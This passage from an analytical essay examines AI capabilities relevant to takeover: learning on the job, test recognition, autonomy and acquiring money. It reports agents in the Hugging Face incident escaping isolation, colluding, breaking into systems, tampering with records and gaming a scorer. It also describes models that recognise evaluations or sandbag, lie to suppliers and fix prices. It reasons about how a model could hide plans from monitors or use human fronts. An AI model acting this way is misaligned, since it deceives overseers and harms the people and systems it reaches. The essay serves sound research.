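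*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) explains why ordinary training may not give models the knowledge people gain on the job. Models learn by trial and error from thousands of attempts, so they improve fastest where a computer can run the same situation repeatedly. Coding is ideal because a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a program. Even ordering goods online is harder, since Amazon would block a thousand bots practising on its checkout page, and nobody can rerun an election to find out which speech won it. Patel doubts that a model trained only on repeatable tasks could have given Lyndon Johnson better advice than his own judgement in the 1948 Texas Senate race.

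If he is right, this weakness affects hacking much less than strategizing and social manipulation, which depend heavily on knowing particular people. Still, a system might make up for not knowing them by reading. A hacker who read ten years of an organisation's emails might learn much of what they would have learned by working there for that long. How well this works would depend on how much people write down.

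### Measuring memory and learning

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten equally weighted abilities, taken from a theory of human intelligence. One is long-term memory storage, which they test by asking the system, for example, to name a person it met yesterday or to format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%, but both scored zero on this ability.

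In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the ten scores equally, because a system that can't retain anything between sessions loses at most ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system that scores 90% overall could still have a form of amnesia, and recommend reporting all ten scores.

The zero also reflects the framework's view that long contexts and searchable records are "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a missing ability, rather than memory. An employer might not care about the difference if the workarounds were good enough for the work.

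*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems learn on the job. It has six sequences of problems in fields such as software, sales forecasting and poker, and each sequence has a hidden pattern that a system can discover only by working through the problems. In one, a system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure table names. It can make at most 15 lookups per question, and its score is the share of these lookups it leaves unused. Halfway through, the designers rename the tables, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

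A good score could simply mean that the model was good to begin with. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its memory and once with a fresh start for every problem, and calculate

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where *r* is the average score and *r*ₘₐₓ is the best possible one. A system that saves 40% of its budget without memory and 55% with it has a gain of 25%, or a quarter of the improvement available. Some of their results, averaged over the six sequences, were as follows.

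| System | Model | What it keeps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The whole history | 25.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One conversation, summarised when it gets long | 23.9% |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | Extracted memories, with the ten most relevant retrieved at each step | 20.2% |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | The whole history | 20.1% |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes that the model writes for itself | 18.2% |
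| ACE | GPT-5.4 | A playbook updated after each problem | 8.6% |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | Notes that the model writes for itself | 7.8% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats systems designed to manage memory. Their results clearly support this for ACE. With GPT-5.4, they also clearly support it for the notepad, but Mem0 did as well as plain context. On the public leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Mem0 leads plain context by 22.4% to 18.9%, but the margins of error are wide enough that either could be better.

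The systems learned most in sales forecasting and in mapping radio transmitters. They learned almost nothing in poker, software or clinical studies, where coincidences in the data seemed to mislead them. They often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. GPT-5.4 with plain context adapted within each stage of a sequence but carried almost nothing over when the conditions changed. For an AI that wanted influence over people, stale beliefs could be worse than none, for example if they led it to trust an ally who had changed sides.

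The 25% is a poor measure of how far AI lags behind people, because the benchmark has no human scores yet, leaves out methods that update the weights, and has at most 120 problems per sequence. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed no models released after April, so it can't show whether newer ones learn better.

### ARC-AGI-3

A newer model learned much better on another test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small puzzle games that a player must work out without being told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so it measures how quickly the player learns. People can solve all the games. When the organisation ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%.

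OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes its models' poor results partly to the harness. After each move, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest parts. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead of dropping its oldest parts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

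These were the company's own figures for its own product, but ARC Prize later found the same effect on games it had not made public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores in September on both harnesses, at several settings for how much the model reasons before acting:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's own context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
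| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's headline scores are 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on a different one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared that score with Astra's 99.9%.

Astra's weights were the same in all eight runs, so it did not learn by changing them. The model worked out the rules, and its scores depended on how much of that work the harness preserved. Astra scored higher with OpenAI's context management and no reasoning before its moves than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

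The model matters too, as Sol and Astra performed very differently on the same standard harness. ARC Prize was struck by how precise and compact Astra's notes were. Astra invented a shorthand for the position of objects, the effect of each control and the moves it planned. A stronger model can thus partly make up for a poor memory by writing better notes. Astra also did better on the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it put more of its thinking into notes that the harness kept.

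With OpenAI's context management, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn faster than people within a session. But the games are short and their rules never change. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

### Could contexts, notes and broad training be enough?

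ARC-AGI-3 supports the view that models don't need to change their weights at all to learn on the job. If an employee takes six months to become useful, a large enough context window could hold six months of experience. Models can also store many skills as software. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze game, then others to handle combat and moving guards. At least for work on a computer, such a program can preserve a skill that written instructions would describe badly.

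Patel doubts that this would scale. He argues that people don't keep a complete record of their lives and that compressing experience helps them generalise. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model may do worse when its context is longer than those it trained on. Patel takes this as a sign that skill at short tasks doesn't automatically carry over to long ones.

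Another reply is that companies could train models on so many situations that few jobs would present new ones. Patel accepts that nobody knows how well such training generalises. But *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that if models will soon learn on the job, it is pointless to teach them every piece of office software in advance, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't close. This argument seems too simple, because training in advance could be worth paying for during the years before models learn well, and it could help them learn.

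### Training the weights on experience

Some researchers have been trying to solve the problem in the model's weights. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, November 2025) proposed treating a model as a set of smaller learning problems. In Google's prototype, called Hope, some parts change quickly to deal with the immediate context, and others change slowly to capture lasting patterns. Google reported that Hope did better than a standard design on tests of language and common sense. Goodhart said this did not solve forgetting.

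The same line of research led to *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), which describes a method modelled on sleep. A model gathers experience while awake and moves it into longer-term memory while asleep. A smaller network passes what it has learned to a larger one with spare capacity for new knowledge. In a further stage called dreaming, the model tries to improve itself. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October, presents this as a way to keep adding facts and improving reasoning with less forgetting. These claims rest on Google's own experiments, which include tests of absorbing new facts and learning from a few examples. None of the experiments shows a model getting better at a real job over several months.

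Products have moved faster, though their figures come from the companies that sell them. PaperAgent reports in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding 'Dreaming' to Their LLMs* that Anthropic's agents can now review their history after a session. This reportedly raised task completion sixfold at Harvey, a legal technology company, though that increase is hard to interpret without the starting rate. OpenAI's version reportedly raised successful recall in ChatGPT from 41.5% to 82.8%. Recalling a user's preferences is useful, but it is much easier than learning a trade.

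People in the industry disagree about how long the rest will take. Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning within a year, but expected human-level learning to take another five to ten years.

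### What the gap would cost an AI seeking power

Bostrom's idea of indirect reach suggests that a system superhuman at AI research would soon give itself the ability to learn on the job. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, made a similar argument in reply to Patel. He expected AI systems to become superhuman programmers by about early 2028, and then to speed up research so much that advances that seem due in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. *AI 2027* describes an intermediate stage where a company retrains its model every week, and then every day, on data from real work.

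Greenblatt thinks AI systems could automate AI research before they learn from experience as efficiently as people do. AI systems are worse than people at judging whether they have done something well, and they learn less from each attempt, but he sees both as differences of degree. He estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime and that companies would soon use 10²⁷ to train one model, which is about 3,300 times as many. A system that learned as efficiently as a brain with that much computation would probably be vastly superhuman.

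Copies could also share what they learn. A thousand copies working for a month would have about 83 years of experience between them, and Patel thinks a model able to pool that experience could become a superintelligence without further breakthroughs. In his 2026 essay he notes that models already work inside many organisations and have access to knowledge that exists nowhere else, though companies mostly don't train on it. Pooling has limits, because knowing one firm's office politics is of little use in another and customers would object to a model that passed on their secrets. Those limits would matter less to an AI trying to manipulate the firms it worked for.

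Where an AI stores its memories would affect how well it could hide preparations for a takeover. Developers can easily search plain-text notes, but nobody can yet reliably read a plan from a model's weights. An AI that could remember only through notes would have to hide them or make them look harmless.

Pooling and better learning methods don't shorten every delay. To find out how a minister behaves in a crisis, a system has to wait for a crisis, cause one, or find a record of an earlier one. If the records are good, a system that read them might know the minister well within an hour. Otherwise it would have to guess or rely on somebody who had worked with the minister for years.

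## Why do situational awareness and autonomy appear on newer lists?

An AI system that knew everything about a firm or a minister could use that knowledge for its own ends only if it understood its own situation and could act without being asked. Bostrom listed neither ability because he assumes both in his scenario. His seed AI improves itself on purpose, and its covert phase requires it to know that people are watching.

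Language models made both assumptions doubtful. A company trains a model to continue human-written text, and then to answer requests. Most of that text is older than the model, so the model learns a lot about the world but little about itself beyond what its developers add and what it can infer from descriptions of earlier models. A chatbot also acts only when someone sends it a message, and it stops after replying.

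Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether such a system knows what it is and how much it can do unprompted. This helps explain why Shevlane and colleagues listed situational awareness as a separate dangerous capability. Companies also watch for autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) note in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that Anthropic's safety policy treats even low-level autonomous capabilities as a sign of significantly higher risk.

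### What situational awareness consists of

*Taken out of context* (2023) defines situational awareness more strictly than Shevlane and colleagues do. A model must also know in technical detail how companies train, test and release models like it, and know that these facts apply to itself. Philosophers call this last requirement self-locating knowledge. Brad Pitt would lack it if he knew many facts about Brad Pitt but didn't know that he was Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could explain how companies test chatbots for safety without recognizing that the explanation might apply to its current conversation.

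An AI seeking power could benefit from knowing what it is, knowing whether people are testing it, and using this knowledge to decide how to act. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it might correctly name its maker because its instructions include the name, but fail to notice an obvious test. It might also notice the test without changing its behavior.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) split the ability into seven parts. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), one part gave models short passages of text and asked whether they came from testing or real use. Later researchers have concentrated on that question and replaced the short passages with whole conversations, which contain many more clues.

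### Can models tell when people are testing them?

Some models write that they suspect they are being tested. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus was asked to find a particular sentence in a long text, and it wrote that somebody might have put the sentence there as a joke or to check whether the model was paying attention. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on tests of scheming.

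Such remarks can become more common during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model and the tests run on it, reports a rise from 20% to 80% during training. The two companies used different tests, so these figures don't show whose models are more aware.

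Li and colleagues note that recent system cards describe evaluation awareness in many leading models. They treat how often models mention being tested as a lower limit on this awareness, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Models that don't reason in writing before they answer mention tests less than 1% of the time, but it isn't obvious from their behaviour that they are unaware of them.

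Their benchmark therefore uses direct questions about 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads each conversation and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether it seems to have arisen naturally, with informal language and spontaneous replies. The model's score for a conversation is the share of answers that point to a test.

Li and colleagues summarise the scores with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored highest among that company's tested models. OpenAI's three models, for example, scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83 in order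 of release. Anthropic's larger gain is probably partly due to model size, since Haiku is its small model.

These measurements depend on details that earlier studies overlooked. A question that reveals awareness in one model may work no better than chance in another, and using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The models were also influenced by which AI had taken part in a conversation, and all of them found real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most convincing, mainly because of how it writes. Differences of this kind explained about 11% of the variance in the scores for real conversations, so a model can seem to recognise a test when it is only responding to writing style.

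The benchmark measures what a model can do when somebody raises the question. Li and colleagues don't measure whether it would consider the question unprompted and then change its behaviour, which is harder to test. The best evidence that awareness affects behaviour comes from studies of activations, the numbers a network calculates as it runs. Several groups, including Anthropic, found activation patterns linked to awareness of being tested. When they strengthened or removed these patterns, the models behaved differently on safety tests.

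### What this does to other measurements

A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also score too well by exploiting the fact that it is in a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR measured its time horizon. In tests of behaviour, a model might behave well because people are checking, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. An evaluator who knows only that the model was aware of the test can't tell whether the result is too high or too low.

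This makes every capability measurement less certain, and those most relevant to takeover are among the easiest to doubt. Companies train models hard to do well on ordinary benchmarks, so a model has little reason to fail a mathematics test on purpose. It would have more reason to fail a hacking test if it expected its developers to restrict it for scoring well.

A model with an AUROC of 0.89 would misjudge some conversations, but it could still avoid misbehaving in front of evaluators most of the time by assuming that it was under test unless it had strong evidence otherwise. Suppose that its scores for test conversations and real ones follow two bell curves of the same width. If it set its threshold so that it mistook only one test in 100 for real use, it would still correctly recognise about 28% of real conversations. If it mistook only one test in 1,000, it would recognise about 9%.

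This is an illustration, since real scores may not follow bell curves and a model's most confident judgements may be wrong. But 9% of a billion conversations is 90 million, so a system that needed only a few safe opportunities could find them even if it behaved perfectly in nearly every test.

Evaluators can respond by making tests more like real use. For example, they can take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model being tested write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages, so it is hard to build a realistic test from another model's conversations. They recommend using real conversations with models from the same family, but a company may not have a record of real use for a model it hasn't released.

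### Autonomy as skill and as permission

People use "autonomy" both for what a system can do without help and for what others let it do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes published scales that grade autonomy by the agent's performance, the agent's role, or the user's role. One, by Morris and colleagues, links higher levels of autonomy to progress towards artificial general intelligence. Feng and colleagues instead treat autonomy as a decision developers make about how far to design an agent to work without its user's involvement.

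One example is a single agent that can browse the web, write code and use the programs on a computer. The user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release. The model and its tools stay the same at every level.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
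| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the two divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The user's main job is to give or refuse approval |
| 5 | Observer | The user watches |

A simple agent with only a calculator can have more autonomy than a highly skilled one, if the simple agent runs in the background all day with nobody checking it and the skilled one must consult its user before every action.

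Skill and permission still affect each other. People will usually stop delegating to an agent that keeps failing at long tasks, and give more freedom to one that rarely fails. The scale by Morris and colleagues may therefore fairly describe what tends to happen, even though developers do not have to allow every kind of autonomy that a model could handle.

### How much of its own development Claude leads

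Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to the company's own R&D Automation Index. Claude either led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work.

The ratings use a scale of 0 to 5 from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than 60 tasks in AI research and is modelled on an American government database of jobs. At level 0, AI adds nothing. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the parts together. At level 4, or "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. At level 5, AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement.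 Anthropic found no area at level 5.

Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic based its figures on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings, as its September post on the index acknowledges. Nobody outside the company can check the records or the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its staff, which could make later figures more trustworthy. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, finds in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish.

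The share that Claude leads in the index could rise because Claude has improved or because researchers have become more willing to hand over a whole task and check only the result. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to come from willingness alone, but the ratings don't separate the two effects.

Anthropic's monitoring of this work is also mostly automatic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 of the over one billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and selected about 100,000 a week for further automated checks, and people saw the 50 or so most serious. A system that could fool the monitors would therefore have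 much more freedom than its official permission suggests.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and find a hidden answer by exploiting one specific flaw in a program. Instead, agents got round the controls that separated them, found one another and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that "no human directed" the agents' actions.

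Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace soon joined in.

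Most of the agents that used the board had tasks they could not solve. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had defeated every OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents knew that they were in a test and reasoned at length about how to pass it. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

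Here, evaluation awareness contributed to much worse behaviour, although the usual worry is that it might make a model behave better than it otherwise would. At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed clear interest in tampering with those records. In every case the investigators saw, the agents aimed to fool the scorer rather than people.

The incident is good evidence that agents can act collectively without instructions from people. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts because the results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their task. They joined because they thought the research would be useful to everyone on the board and they tended to help other agents.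 About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal research model, so their cooperation is little evidence of whether different systems would form an alliance.

The incident is weaker evidence that AI systems want power. The agents sought access to computers to pass a test, and neither report contains evidence of a plan beyond that. Their cooperation probably came from training. OpenAI trains some models to divide work among several agents, and believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation of that training. The agents also didn't always work together well, as some ignored requests to pause and blocked other agents' work.

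The numbers are more reliable than the account of motives. Wijk and colleagues had only six days, and OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the report. They couldn't question the main model. There were too many records to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied, but say they might not have noticed.

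OpenAI's own systems raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how important this was.

### Separate powers, or conditions for using the others?

A system that could out-plan the rest of civilisation could easily work out what it was. Its training text describes language models, the companies that make them and the tests those companies run, so the system would only need to recognise that the description fitted it. This part of situational awareness would either come with strategizing or follow soon afterwards.

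It is harder for a system to know whether it is being tested, because the testers control some of the evidence. If they could copy a real situation exactly, no system, however intelligent, could tell the copy from the original. A superhuman strategist could wait for a situation that would be too difficult to fake, such as a long project involving thousands of people, but waiting gives its opponents more time. Better reasoning therefore only partly removes the limit on what the system can find out.

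A system with no situational awareness could still be an excellent hacker or inventor, but it would be unlikely to use those skills against the people in charge of it, because it wouldn't know that it had anything to hide or anyone to escape from. Situational awareness is therefore better understood as a condition for using the six superpowers in a takeover than as a seventh superpower. Its absence gives much less protection against misuse, because a person who controlled the system could tell it which computers to attack and when.

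The question has no single answer for autonomy because the word can mean a skill or a permission. The skill is mostly the ability to carry out long tasks and recover from mistakes. An agent's permission to act on its own is a kind of power, like money or authority, and a system without it could try to take or earn it.

The agents in July took autonomy without permission and lost it when OpenAI found out. OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights, delayed training runs and tightened its controls. A system that earned permission by doing useful work would be in a safer position, because nobody would have a reason to raise the alarm. Anthropic gave Claude a much larger role in its research over six months, without Claude breaking any rules. A company can withdraw permission, but this gets harder as more of its work depends on the agents.

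## Can AI systems acquire money, computing power and property?

Even an AI system that runs most of a company's research uses the company's computers, and the company keeps what the research earns. To pursue its own goals for long, the system would probably need resources that nobody else could simply take away. Bostrom's list seems to include ways to get them, since it has economic productivity, which covers making money, and hacking, which covers stealing it.

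AI systems produce wealth but don't own it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic take in tens of billions of dollars a year for work that their models do, and the money belongs to the companies. If the models became ten times as productive, the companies would own the additional money too.

### Earning, owning, defending and converting

Acquiring resources involves four steps:

- Earning means getting hold of money or other assets, whether by trade or by theft.
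- Owning means having a right to them that courts and other people recognise.
- Defending means keeping them when rivals, thieves, creditors or governments try to take them.
- Converting means turning them into something more useful, such as computing power, labour or political influence.

An AI system that steals $1 million in cryptocurrency has the money but doesn't own it, because theft doesn't transfer ownership. The system can spend the money for as long as it keeps the wallet's key secret and the police can't trace the funds. To rent servers, it may have to give a cloud company a name and address. If the company learns where the money came from, it can close the account, and the system then loses the servers too.

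The six superpowers cover earning money well. A system that is good at technology research can also turn money into factories or weapons. Strategizing would help a system defend its property, for example by spreading it across many countries. But no skill makes a system an owner, because ownership depends on the law.

### Can an AI system own anything?

American law doesn't treat AI systems as persons, so an AI can't hold title to a building, open a bank account in its own name or sue someone who steals from it. It also can't make binding contracts, which are one way people come to trust strangers.

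SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* explains that the law treats companies as persons because this makes it convenient for them to sign contracts and own property. Being non-human is therefore not an obstacle in itself. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, argues that lawyers could plausibly extend the reasoning behind corporate rights to AI systems, because law develops by analogy.

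Several American states are trying to prevent this by denying AI systems legal personhood. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. In April, Tennessee's legislature sent one to the governor, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which argues that states should keep their options open instead.

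A Missouri bill would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including land and financial accounts, according to a summary from the Missouri House of Representatives. It would also void any company's appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager.

These laws change less than they seem to, since AI systems had no right to own property before. They mostly stop courts and later legislatures from gradually moving towards such a right. They don't stop an AI from using property that belongs to somebody else. A company with a human director who does whatever the AI suggests would probably remain legal in most places.

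### Human fronts and payment systems

An AI system that can't own anything can work through a person or company that can. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents on real businesses, has tried this openly. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, say in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. They gave an agent named Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card to set up and run a shop.

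Luna, an AI that runs a boutique in San Francisco, made nearly all the decisions about the stock, logo and interior, and hired two people after advertising on a jobs website. But humans signed the lease and helped with the permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Andon Labs, which made Luna, employs the staff and guarantees their pay. So Luna manages a business whose contracts and assets all belong to Andon Labs.

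A person who secretly held property for an AI would legally own it and could sell it or keep the profits. The AI couldn't go to court, so it would have to rely on paying the person well, deceiving them or threatening them.

An AI system could also hide its identity by using a crypto wallet, which avoids the identity checks that banks make. This is one reason some people in the industry expect AI agents to prefer such wallets, according to cryptonewz (2026). Card networks also tend to charge a minimum of around 30 cents, which makes very small payments uneconomic. A rival system, x402, handles them in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. Visa counted about 109.6 million x402 payments since the system's launch in May 2025, worth roughly $15 million in total, or about 14 cents each on average. Some of this activity was artificial, according to cryptonewz,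 so real demand may be smaller than the number of payments implies.

Larger companies have since launched payment systems or standards for AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Stripe, Google and Mastercard all did so within a year of one another. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation launched a body to look after x402, with Visa, Mastercard and Amazon Web Services among its founding members, according to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*.

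Most of these systems let an agent spend somebody else's money. In *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, the law firm Fenwick lists checking that a user authorised a payment among the problems the new systems have to solve. Mastercard (2026) expects people to delegate only if they can set limits, see what the agent is doing, override it and get their money back. These features would hinder an AI trying to act independently. Payments between programs would suit it better, because it could use them to buy small amounts of computing power directly.

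### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, tests whether an AI agent can earn money by running a simulated vending machine. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. Each task is easy, but performance often deteriorated over a long run. Some models turned a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in what Steel.dev calls "meltdown" loops. These failures showed no clear link to the context window filling up, so a larger window alone wouldn't have fixed them.

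*Vending-Bench* counts acquiring capital as a dual-use ability, one that can do harm as well as good. Running a shop tests this ability better than selling a single item does, because a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards, as *AutoVend* (2026) points out.

The second version of the test simulates a year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, but that figure doesn't come from a person playing the test.

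Futurism reported that Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into just under $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned the same amount into just over $8,000. Claude Opus 5 held the record by August 2026, with $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That is more than 20 times the starting money but less than a fifth of the human estimate. TechRepublic describes the simulation as competitive, so the figure may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

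Newer models don't always earn more. In a talk covered by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson said that Opus 4.8 and Fable had both done worse than the older Opus 4.7, and that his team at first suspected the benchmark was faulty. He linked Opus 4.8's drop to Anthropic removing a part of its training that developed business skills. If he is right, earning money depends partly on specific training, and a model can improve in general while getting worse at business.

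Honesty might explain part of the difference in scores. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models used deceptive and power-seeking tactics to raise their balances, and that Opus 4.8 largely stopped. It still formed price cartels, but less often. The tactics returned with the next model, Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model lying to a supplier about a cheaper rival offer and forming price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. But dishonesty can't fully explain the scores, since Fable 5 used these tactics and still earned less than Opus 4.7.

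In one run, Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This goes beyond earning money, because the model planned to use its stock to gain power over someone else. Such plans raise the score if they make money. A real company that fixed prices would risk prosecution and might lose its profits to fines.

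### Project Vend

Real customers are harder to deal with. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, as an agent named Claudius. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs charged it by the hour for physical work such as restocking.

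Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused orders for sensitive items, but it lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, saying it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also sold tungsten cubes, which became a craze after a joke request, for less than they cost. Employees easily talked it into discounts. After one pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

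It also spent part of two days claiming to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

For the second phase, Anthropic used the newer models Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 and gave Claudius better tools, including one that showed what it had paid for each item. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared and that the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

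Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It used the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks it had many of the same blind spots.

These figures don't show that an AI could run a business alone. Claudius couldn't make purchases without a human, and people delivered the goods and rescued it from bad deals. It and its chief executive nearly signed a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 American law forbids. The scale was also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records just over $14,000 in total sales from seven machines.

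### Paying its own way

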